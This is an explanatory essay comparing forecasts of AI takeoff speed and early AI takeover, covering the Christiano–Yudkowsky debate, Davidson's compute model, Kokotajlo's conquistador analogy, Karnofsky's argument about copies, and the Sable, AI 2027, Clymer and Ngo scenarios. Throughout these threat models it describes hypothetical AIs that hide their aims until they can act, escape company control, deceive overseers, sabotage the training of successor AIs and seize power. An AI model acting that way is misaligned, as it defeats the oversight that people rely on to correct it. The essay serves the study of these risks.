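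Christiano had meant to set a standard that no plausible historical case would meet, but conceded that he had not. He also doubted the ancient figures and suspected that better ones would make the early accelerations look gentler. This doubt is reasonable, since estimates of output that far back are mostly estimates of population. But the exceptions are still a problem for his view, because farming is one of the few changes in history that people compare with advanced AI.

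Evidence from individual technologies gives him more support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a low base rate for large jumps in technology. It excludes cases where something goes from not existing to existing, as scooters once did. Much of the dispute is about whether superintelligence will resemble those cases or an advance in an existing technology.

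### Would the economy let early AI in?

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, with no boom beforehand. He thought that laws and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from raising output much. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that getting permission to sell it takes the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour would add almost nothing. Perfect machine translation, he also argued, would not open borders to workers, and a car that drives itself well in 99 percent of situations is nearly worthless on ordinary roads. A new city with fenced roads could use such cars, but he doubted that anyone would be allowed to build one.

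Ajeya Cotra and Christiano replied that he had chosen the slowest parts of the economy. They said housing and healthcare would lag in any scenario, and explosive growth would start in industries that customers rarely see and governments regulate less, such as chip factories, solar panels, mining equipment, shipping and software. Christiano guessed that by the time AI took over its own improvement, developing and making computer hardware and software would account for 10 to 20 percent of world output.

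Yudkowsky conceded that a rise in world output of only about 10 percent would look much more like part of his own story if it happened because the production of computing power had quadrupled. Such an economy might fail Christiano's doubling test while the industry that matters most for AI was growing explosively.

Christiano also accepted that his forecast depends on people using AI as it improves. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, and then one day changed their minds. Commenters on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, discussed a related possibility, a slow takeoff with no economic consequences, though one of them could not see how that could happen. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that it might, at least for a few years, if AI improved steadily while most of its uses had not yet been approved.

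### Earlier versions that do not matter

Yudkowsky's other objection would apply even in an economy with no regulators. He accepts that a slightly worse AI will always come first, but thinks it may make no difference. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, and it produced almost no power. Similarly, no currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and drew a tenth of its transactions.

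His most interesting example concerns an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing, it will probably get caught, so it waits until it can hide everything, and then acts. A small increase in ability therefore changes its behaviour completely, and the operators see no small rebellion that might have warned them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from early failures, but less of a problem for Christiano's economic forecast, because an AI that is waiting can still do profitable work and probably has strong reasons to.

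They also disagreed about where the dangerous system would come from. Christiano expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by then, which would make it hard for anyone to get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought the money might go to the wrong approaches. He argued that the Wright brothers did not need to outspend everyone working on transport, because hardly anyone else was working on their kind of machine. Christiano answered that such inventions usually matter little until people have made them much better, and by the time aeroplanes were important, aviation was becoming an industry with many competitors. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme plausible case, and even that took years and a couple of percent of American spending on munitions.

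Christiano and Yudkowsky both treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a test case. Christiano first estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was about five or six years ahead of the previous trend, then redid the calculation and raised this to ten. He still thought the jump fitted his view, because hardly anyone had spent serious money on Go before DeepMind did. Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen a measure of progress in hindsight that made the jump look smaller. Ten years is a large jump, so Christiano's position depends on AI research attracting much more effort and money than computer Go did before DeepMind.

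Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano might disagree less about the technology than they thought. Yudkowsky said the move from subhuman to superhuman AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano expected roughly the upper end of that range. They disagreed more about how earlier systems would already have changed the world.

Christiano gave a probability of about 30 percent to a fast takeoff by his test, and 10 to 20 percent to the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. Yudkowsky called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first.

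### What each side would bet on

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to name something they could check before the end of the world. He proposed a bet that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before then. Yudkowsky doubted it, and said that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. But the bet was flawed because Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first, and then no one would be alive to pay him.

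They also considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant. Christiano expected it to start below $10 million a year and roughly double every year. Yudkowsky would have bet on less steady growth, but he would not have been surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years or improved enormously in two. This annoyed Christiano, who thought that a view compatible with almost any result should not get credit when the result is dramatic.

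In early 2022 they did agree on one bet, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded the bet.

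The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, who had also thought it unlikely, though less unlikely than Christiano had. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything it had managed. So Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but the medal did not show a sudden leap that summer.

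In 2023 Christiano proposed a different measure, the yearly revenue of large general-purpose AI systems before explosive growth begins. He expected it to reach tens of trillions of dollars. He thought people who expect a fast takeoff should spread their guesses across the range from $10 million to $10 trillion, which spans six factors of ten. Each factor of ten that revenue passes without a takeoff is then evidence against their view. By his reckoning, revenue had already reached $1 billion, a third of the way through that range, and $100 billion would be two thirds of the way.

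Steven Byrnes rejected the procedure. He thinks language models are not an early form of the AI that matters, so his belief in a sudden jump implies nothing about how much money they make. Christiano replied that it does imply a limit on that revenue, because if language models transform the world before the new algorithm Byrnes expects arrives, the takeoff will have been gradual, whatever the algorithm does afterwards. Christiano seems right, though revenue in the billions is far below the level at which the two views conflict.

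### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast is the most detailed attempt to quantify a gradual takeoff. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the calculation is essentially a distance divided by a speed.

The distance is how much more *effective compute* developers need to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of the methods. If methods improve tenfold, the same chips count as ten times as many. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The evidence is thin. As Astral Codex Ten explains, more and less capable people differ by less than a factor of ten in brain size, which suggests the distance is small. But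 GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the step between them seems smaller than the step from doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to doing them all.

The speed depends on spending, chips and methods. Before adding complications, Davidson estimated that effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year if people did all the research. At that rate, it would cover the distance in eight years.

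| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human effort only, simple version | 8 |
| Human effort only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI helps with research and raises investment | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of assumptions | 3 |

The drop from twelve years to five comes from feedback. Better AI attracts more investment and helps design better chips and training methods, all of which produce better AI.

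Davidson limits this feedback with a standard formula from economics, in which slow tasks hold up fast ones. A simplified version with two equally important inputs is:

output = (½ × machines^−0.5 + ½ × thinking^−0.5)^−2

If both inputs equal 1, output is 1. If thinking becomes unlimited while machines stay at 1, the second term disappears and output rises only to 4. Davidson's full model of the economy has the same fourfold limit. In research, experiments and training runs correspond to the machines. The exponent of −0.5 comes from fairly similar economic settings, but nobody has data on an economy with 100 million artificial researchers.

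That figure is Davidson's illustration of what happens when AI reaches human level. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that can train one human-level AI can immediately run an enormous number of copies. Davidson supposed that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take 4 million years of researchers' work. 100 million copies would do that work in about two weeks, though Davidson gave a rounder figure of a month. He therefore guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year.

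Davidson's model leaves out both sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and deployment, so he adjusted its results by eye. He estimated a 10 percent chance that the step from 20 to 100 percent takes less than about four months, a 50 percent chance that it takes less than three years, and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than twenty. The model assumes that existing methods would reach human level with enough computing power, so it cannot settle the argument with Byrnes. Some of its dates also soon became outdated. It predicted that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already described that date as far too late.

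The three-year estimate fits Christiano's view less well than it first appears to. Davidson thinks that AI able to do every cognitive task could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. At the start of the three years, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, far short of doubling it. Nearly all of the growth Christiano expects would therefore have to come from systems built during those three years, and firms would have to put each one to work almost as soon as it existed. If firms took five years to do so, AI could become able to take over before output had doubled, even though no single technical advance was sudden. Delays like this are one reason Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using world output as the measure.

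## The view that a modest advantage is enough, before growth accelerates

In *Against GDP as a metric*, Kokotajlo argues that whether faster growth or an AI takeover comes first depends largely on delays in adoption. Both would be effects of more capable AI, but each requires AI to have certain abilities and then takes some time to happen. Since the abilities and the delays may differ, he sees no reason to assume that the two events will come close together, and thinks that anyone who expects them to should explain why.

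### Two abilities and two delays

Suppose "growth ability" means AI that could raise world growth well above the recent 3 percent, to perhaps 9 percent a year, once firms had adopted it. "Takeover ability" means AI that could bring about the point of no return if it tried. The point of no return comes first if:

date of takeover ability + takeover delay < date of growth ability + growth delay

The dates in this example are invented.

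| | Ability exists | Delay | Effect arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Point of no return** | 2031 | 1 year | 2032 |
| **Faster growth, if firms adopt AI slowly** | 2029 | 5 years | 2034 |
| **Faster growth, if firms adopt AI quickly** | 2029 | 2 years | 2031 |

If firms are slow, the point of no return passes in 2032 while the economy is still growing at 3 percent a year, even though AI that could have tripled that rate has existed for three years. If firms are quick and nothing else changes, the boom starts in 2031 and people get a year's warning. With a growth delay of three years, both would happen in 2032. In general, the point of no return comes first when the growth delay is longer than the sum of the takeover delay and the growth ability's head start, which here is two years.

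Neither case requires a sudden jump in ability, so someone can agree with Christiano that AI will improve gradually and still expect an early takeover.

Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which he thinks Christiano's doubling test gives the wrong answer. In one, firms take years to deploy new AI products. By the time a dangerous system exists, weaker ones are very profitable, many projects are competing, there have been many warning shots, and everyone is alarmed. Economic growth is still 3 percent at the point of no return, and later jumps to 300 percent without a period at around 30 percent. Under the test, this counts as a fast takeoff, although people had years to see it coming.

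In the other scenario, a government requisitions its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return soon passes. Output then doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

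He would rather define a slow takeoff by what the world is like just before the point of no return. He asks whether there have been warning shots, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are much harder to measure than output. If people want a single number to watch, he thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be significantly better than GWP.

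### Why a takeover might take less time

New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs a million dollars a day to run. A government or a rich political faction might pay that much for an adviser that could help it win, but no employer would pay that much to replace a clerk. One such system could therefore gain great political influence long before AI was cheap enough to do millions of people's jobs.

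Growth also depends on things that take years to build. Companies have to design and test new products and robots, then build the factories, while competing with established firms that have already paid for theirs. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all forced costly restructuring, which can reduce output at first. Wars sometimes end in less time than these changes take, and Kokotajlo suspects that political struggles are faster still, though he admits that their length varies widely.

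AI might also become good at politics or war before it has the much broader set of skills needed to speed up the whole economy. People have been wrong before about which skills are hard for machines.

His most distinctive reason is that an AI only has to neutralise the people who would stop it to pass the point of no return. It doesn't have to govern anyone by then, and afterwards delay works in its favour. When he wrote the essay, he described these people as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to help persuade officials that it had worked, and many respected people would probably be telling them so already. He does not expect rivalry between misaligned AIs to save humans, because the European empires fought each other throughout their conquests.

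The opposition is no longer so small. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* noted in 2025 that more than two thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI were against it. Officials can't tell from general dislike which system is unsafe, but that dislike makes it riskier to ignore people who warn about a particular one.

Some of Kokotajlo's other routes don't need an AI with goals of its own. A company that dismisses the risks could use its latest AI to win the argument about them. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market, so it would not accelerate growth even though it could. He also thinks it may be easier to cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, than to accelerate the world economy. He thinks dozens of actors could already cause such a catastrophe, while none could accelerate the world economy.

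He argues that growth figures are a poor guide whether the important skills arrive together or separately. If the skills arrive together, AI will go from doing little to doing nearly everything, as in the classic fast takeoff, and growth figures will come too late to help. If they arrive separately, those needed for a takeover could come before or after those needed for growth. His argument is weaker in the second case because it leaves the order open.

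The obvious objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can bring about a point of no return, so growth should speed up at least a little first. Kokotajlo answers that growth might not accelerate noticeably until AI automates about 30 percent of the tasks people do, and that AI that can do that many tasks could plausibly do the few needed for at least one route to takeover. That is possible, but the first 30 percent will probably be the easiest tasks to automate, and long-term planning, secrecy and persuading hostile people may be among the last.

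He says that "these arguments aren't conclusive" and allows that the point of no return could come when growth accelerates or years afterwards. He later went further, writing that it would probably come before growth accelerated and that most of the risk from AI lay in such cases.

Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, Christiano expected AI products to take far less time to develop than past products did. People could then deploy each generation and accelerate the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. In the example above, this would mean cutting the growth delay from five years to two. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but did not change his position much. Faster development could also shorten the takeover delay if it applied to weapons as well as consumer goods, so Christiano's reply is strongest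 if development speeds up more for businesses than for armies.

### The conquest analogy

Even if Kokotajlo is right about the delays, a modestly capable AI would have the rest of the world against it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that history contradicts the claim that an actor needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. People who make this claim conclude that the actor must either start as a great power or grow much faster than everyone else.

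Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. A rebellion then drove him out of the city. He gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule and began the final assault with them in May 1521.

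Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the seizure of the main Indian Ocean trading ports. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, but he had largely carried out the plan by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the rest was cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which came partly from experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had made such conquests before, and their opponents had never faced one. An AI might get a similar advantage from superior intelligence. It might not need new physical technology if it had better software for drones,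 cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda.

He then uses the European conquests to argue that a takeover can come before rapid growth. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and on the figures he uses, world growth did not really accelerate until about 1850. If AI takeoff resembles the industrial revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, as Christiano once suggested, AI may likewise take control before the economy booms.

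One critic replied with population figures, which are usually used to estimate output that far back. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. The world's growth rate roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18 percent. These rates are low by modern standards but were very high for the time. The critic compared the period to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with the strange events happening during the second doubling. Kokotajlo answered that, on his own figures, an observer would first have noticed the change in about 1700, after the point of no return. But he conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought.

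The conquests may also be poor examples of a small force defeating a large one. Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault, alongside between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and much of the war was an uprising that he organised and later betrayed. Kokotajlo accepts this and suggests picturing a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the advisers have somehow become the real rulers by the end. On this reading, an AI's ability to recruit people matters at least as much as its weapons.

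Disease is a more serious problem for the analogy. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other European diseases, rather than technology or strategy, were the main reason the American empires fell. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. By one estimate, the disease killed 60 to 90 percent of the population within a few years. Africans had more resistance to these diseases, and Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

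Kokotajlo replied that if a small force could conquer a region 10,000 times its size, and disease had cut the region's strength by 90 percent, the force still defeated an opponent a thousand times its size. Barnett thought a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its power, because too few people are left to give orders or carry them out. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

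Barnett's point about collapse seems right for Mexico and Peru, so Afonso is Kokotajlo's strongest example, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso's conquests fell far short of a takeover, since he took ports and left the great empires of Asia in place.

Kokotajlo also considers whether he simply picked conquerors who succeeded. He doubts it, because all three came from the same small corner of Europe within a few decades, and the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also guessed from the other two cases that a third must exist, and found Afonso, whom he had not heard of on the morning he began the essay, by looking for one. This makes luck or individual genius a less likely explanation, but three related campaigns are not enough to establish how often an actor with a modest advantage wins. The campaigns were also not all quick, since Spain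 did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### An army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without even Cortés's advantage in skill if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes for the sake of argument that AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, then asks whether they could succeed if each were only about as capable as a skilled human working remotely.

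The calculation uses a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing power as training required to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

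The number of copies depends on how much computing power it takes to train a system compared with running it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power to run, there would be about 3 million of them, more than the American armed forces but far fewer than the human population. This is a realistic possibility, because recent models often do better when they use more computing power on each problem.

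People could try to switch the computers off, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky thinks they could find human allies to provide it, or deceive the companies that own the computers. Allies and remotely operated machines could also do physical work for them. He compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

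Karnofsky doesn't expect an AI takeover before AI has changed the economy. He thinks that by default companies will spread AI through the economy because it is profitable, and the AIs will mostly behave well until they can take control. He also describes an earlier takeover, which could happen if people restrict human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power and leave the rest available to any AI that escapes and copies itself. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

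His argument also implies that Kokotajlo's two abilities, growth and takeover, would arrive at nearly the same time, because several hundred million skilled workers could transform the economy as well as threaten it. Whether transformation or takeover came first would then depend almost entirely on the delays. Copying removes one of the longest delays, the roughly twenty years needed to raise and educate a worker, but it does so for both peaceful and hostile uses.

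### The Sable story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, devotes one of its three parts to a fictional AI called Sable. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The story has five broad stages:

1. A company called Galvanic trains Sable, which develops aims that the company did not intend and conceals them.
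2. Copies of Sable escape the company's control.
3. The copies acquire money, computing power and human helpers.
4. Sable secretly causes a pandemic. People give it far more computing power so that it can look for treatments, and they use AI throughout the economy to replace the workers they have lost.
5. With that computing power, Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people.

Self-improvement comes last in the Sable scenario, which is surprising because Yudkowsky is best known for predicting that a self-improving AI would surpass everyone within weeks. Astral Codex Ten explains that Sable waits because it cannot yet be sure that a smarter version of itself would keep its goals, the same problem its makers failed to solve. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms's defence of the book, adds that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an AI that could not improve itself much until well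 after humanity had lost power, to show that their main argument did not need such improvement. Reviewers still disagree about whether the book depends on a sudden jump in capability. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, also argues that a catastrophe does not require self-improvement, but for a different reason: people might build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI.

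Sable's takeover is early by the definition used here. People use AI throughout the economy by the fourth stage, but they use it to make up for the losses from a plague, and there has been no boom to warn them.

It is harder to say whether Sable's advantage is modest. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book suggests that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. This is close to Karnofsky's argument. But Sable begins with an enormous amount of thinking, and Cortés had no comparable advantage. Its first long run uses 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as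 many thoughts, if each was worth a single word.

Astral Codex Ten objects to the invented technique that makes this possible, which lets Sable become much smarter when it runs on more chips. The review regards it as an extra assumption that moves the story away from a world of many slowly improving AIs, towards one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. AI in Context made a video version without the technique, in which Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, as current language models do. The plot still works without the technique, but that doesn't make it likely, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering parables and fiction instead of evidence.

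Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects more specifically that the world around Sable hardly reacts to AI. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, but holds back to avoid attention. Its makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI has become so capable.

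Events have since given the criticism some support. When Alpöge and Claude produced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in November 2026, the public had been using language models for years and was already arguing about their dangers. But Kraus mainly objects to how ignorant the people in the story are, so the objection has less force against Kokotajlo's version, in which everyone is alarmed and the point of no return still passes before growth accelerates.

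Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they explain that they set it in the near future because that was easier to write. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say that they made events unusually slow and easy to follow, and that a direct leap to superintelligence would also have been plausible. They sketch another path in which AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy while people patch its faults as they appear. Then, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could push humans aside. An economic boom could come before that point, but people might still not know when they had passed it.

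## The view that takeover starts inside an AI company

In the version of early takeover that people have discussed most since 2025, humans lose control inside an AI company. AI improves continuously, as Christiano expects, and nobody has to discover a missing algorithm. But the fastest progress comes from internal deployment, where the company uses its best systems for its own research while customers use older or weaker versions. The company could do this without a sinister motive, because chips that serve customers can't also run experiments, and the best system may be too dangerous to sell.

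The most detailed account is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the project to write a sequel to his 2021 scenario. His main co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

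The scenario measures AI's help with research as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, a week of research improves methods as much as three weeks would without AI. Better methods account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

| Date | Best system inside OpenBrain | Multiplier | What the public sees |
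|---|---|---|---|
| **Early 2026** | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1, after OpenBrain releases it |
| **January 2027** | Agent-2, nearly as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 | Agent-1 and a cheaper version; a rising stock market and a bad job market for junior programmers |
| **March 2027** | Agent-3, a better programmer than any human | 4 | No new OpenBrain release |
| **June 2027** | Agent-3, improved | 10 | No new OpenBrain release |
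| **August 2027** | Agent-3, improved again | 25 | Agent-3-mini, on sale since July; a flood of new apps and start-ups |
| **September 2027** | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | Agent-3-mini; nothing about Agent-4 until a leak in October |

If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain's methods advance in the first nine months of 2027 by what would have taken 113 months, or nearly nine and a half years, at the old human pace. About two thirds of that progress, more than six years' worth, comes in August and September, after OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. A two-month delay between building a system and selling it therefore matters far more than it would at today's pace.

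In January 2027, the only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and many Chinese spies, who steal the model the next month. Britain's AI safety institute does not know about Agent-3, because OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment but defined deployment as external deployment only.

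Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. They want to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. In October someone leaks a memo by the researchers to the *New York Times*. The government then joins OpenBrain's managers on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

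### Two endings, two votes apart

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's rules. Agent-5 is extremely useful, so OpenBrain gives it more freedom in product design, lobbying and defence research. By December 2027, cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders are consulting it for hours a day. According to the scenario, that December was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

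AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Agent-5 could try an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it goes on being helpful. OpenBrain releases it to the public in mid-2028. The armed forces adopt it because they fear China, and it manages new industrial zones that are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that puts a single successor, loyal to neither country, in charge of both countries' chips. That AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years after the point of no return.

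This scenario is a borderline case of early takeover as defined here. The stock market is in a historic boom by August 2027 and output is "ballooning" by December, so AI has visibly affected the economy by the time people lose control. But the boom comes in the same few months as the loss of control, and people take it as good news and by 2028 are mocking the researchers who predicted disaster.

The route through government and industry is also the part of the story that depends most on institutions changing quickly. In late 2026, procurement rules are slowing the Defense Department's adoption of OpenBrain's products. Less than two years later, the department is taking humans out of decisions about weapons because each side's AI reports that the other side is building terrifying new arms. Fear has made armies rush before, but a defense ministry that kept to its usual pace would give people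 many more chances to notice a problem.

The AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending starts with two committee members voting the other way. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside safety researchers, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Progress slows a great deal, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. The government partly makes up for this by buying out the computing power of five trailing American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI chips from 20 to 50 percent.

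Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version in May. The American system obeys its overseers, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. China's leaders never slowed down, and by June 2028 they have given their own misaligned AI a place in the military and probably control of security at their data centres. In July that AI secretly trades away their interests in a deal with the American AI, and in 2030 a coup removes them. So even in the hopeful ending, one of the two governments loses control, much as everyone does in the other ending. The Americans also needed some luck, because AIs had written most of the tests that showed their superintelligence was safe.

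### How the dates have held up

The title of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, made its forecast look more definite than it was. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2025 the project moved its median for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the scenario with events. On the quantities they could measure, progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that would take 49 months, until the middle of 2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. With that adjustment, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence would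 run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Their forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By "fully automated" they mean that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, the same three brought the dates slightly further forward in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they were somewhat more confident in them.

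The details of the February comparison matter more for the order of events than the 65 percent. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and in a later exchange on Second Thoughts one of the graders wrote that revenue had pulled further ahead. The speed-up of research was behind the prediction, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Their figure for the end of 2025 was therefore close to what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the story. A trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had found that experienced programmers took longer when they used early-2025 tools. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that programming speed had doubled, which implies a much smaller effect on research as a whole.

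If the fastest progress happens out of public view, research inside the companies should advance faster than sales. In 2025, sales kept up with the scenario but research did not. This is only weak evidence against the view, because research in the scenario doesn't speed up dramatically until 2027.

The leading American companies were also closer together than predicted, with a lead of perhaps zero to two months. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain can slow down partly because the government gives it its rivals' chips. A company with a lead of a few weeks and no such help would find slowing down harder. One reader of the comparison guessed that customers were now getting the best programming systems only about a month after the companies had them. That short delay would be reassuring at the present pace, but less so at a multiplier of 50, when a month would bring about four years of progress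 at today's rate.

Some people who were more sceptical now find the scenario more plausible. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the project's models and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The story seemed far-fetched to them at the time, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were strikingly close to reality.

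### Clymer's and Ngo's versions

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer tells a faster and more violent story, which he calls his worst nightmare and "not a prediction". In the story, a company called OpenEye uses an AI called U3 for its research, and by March 2026 U3 secretly controls the company's computers. U3 helps start a war between the United States and China, then releases biological weapons.

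Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the early part of such a story more generally in *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (2024). He imagines a laboratory that trains an AI better than the best humans at almost anything people do on a computer. The researchers immediately use it to write their code. If the AI has harmful aims and gains control of the laboratory's servers, it could tamper with the training of the next AI, copy itself elsewhere, or alter the AIs that customers use.

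| | AI Futures Project, race ending | Clymer | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How much of the economy uses AI when people lose control** | AI products are common in office work, and top officials consult the best system | AI can replace about 20 percent of knowledge workers, and firms are still adapting | Human-level AI already helps with a wide range of tasks across society |
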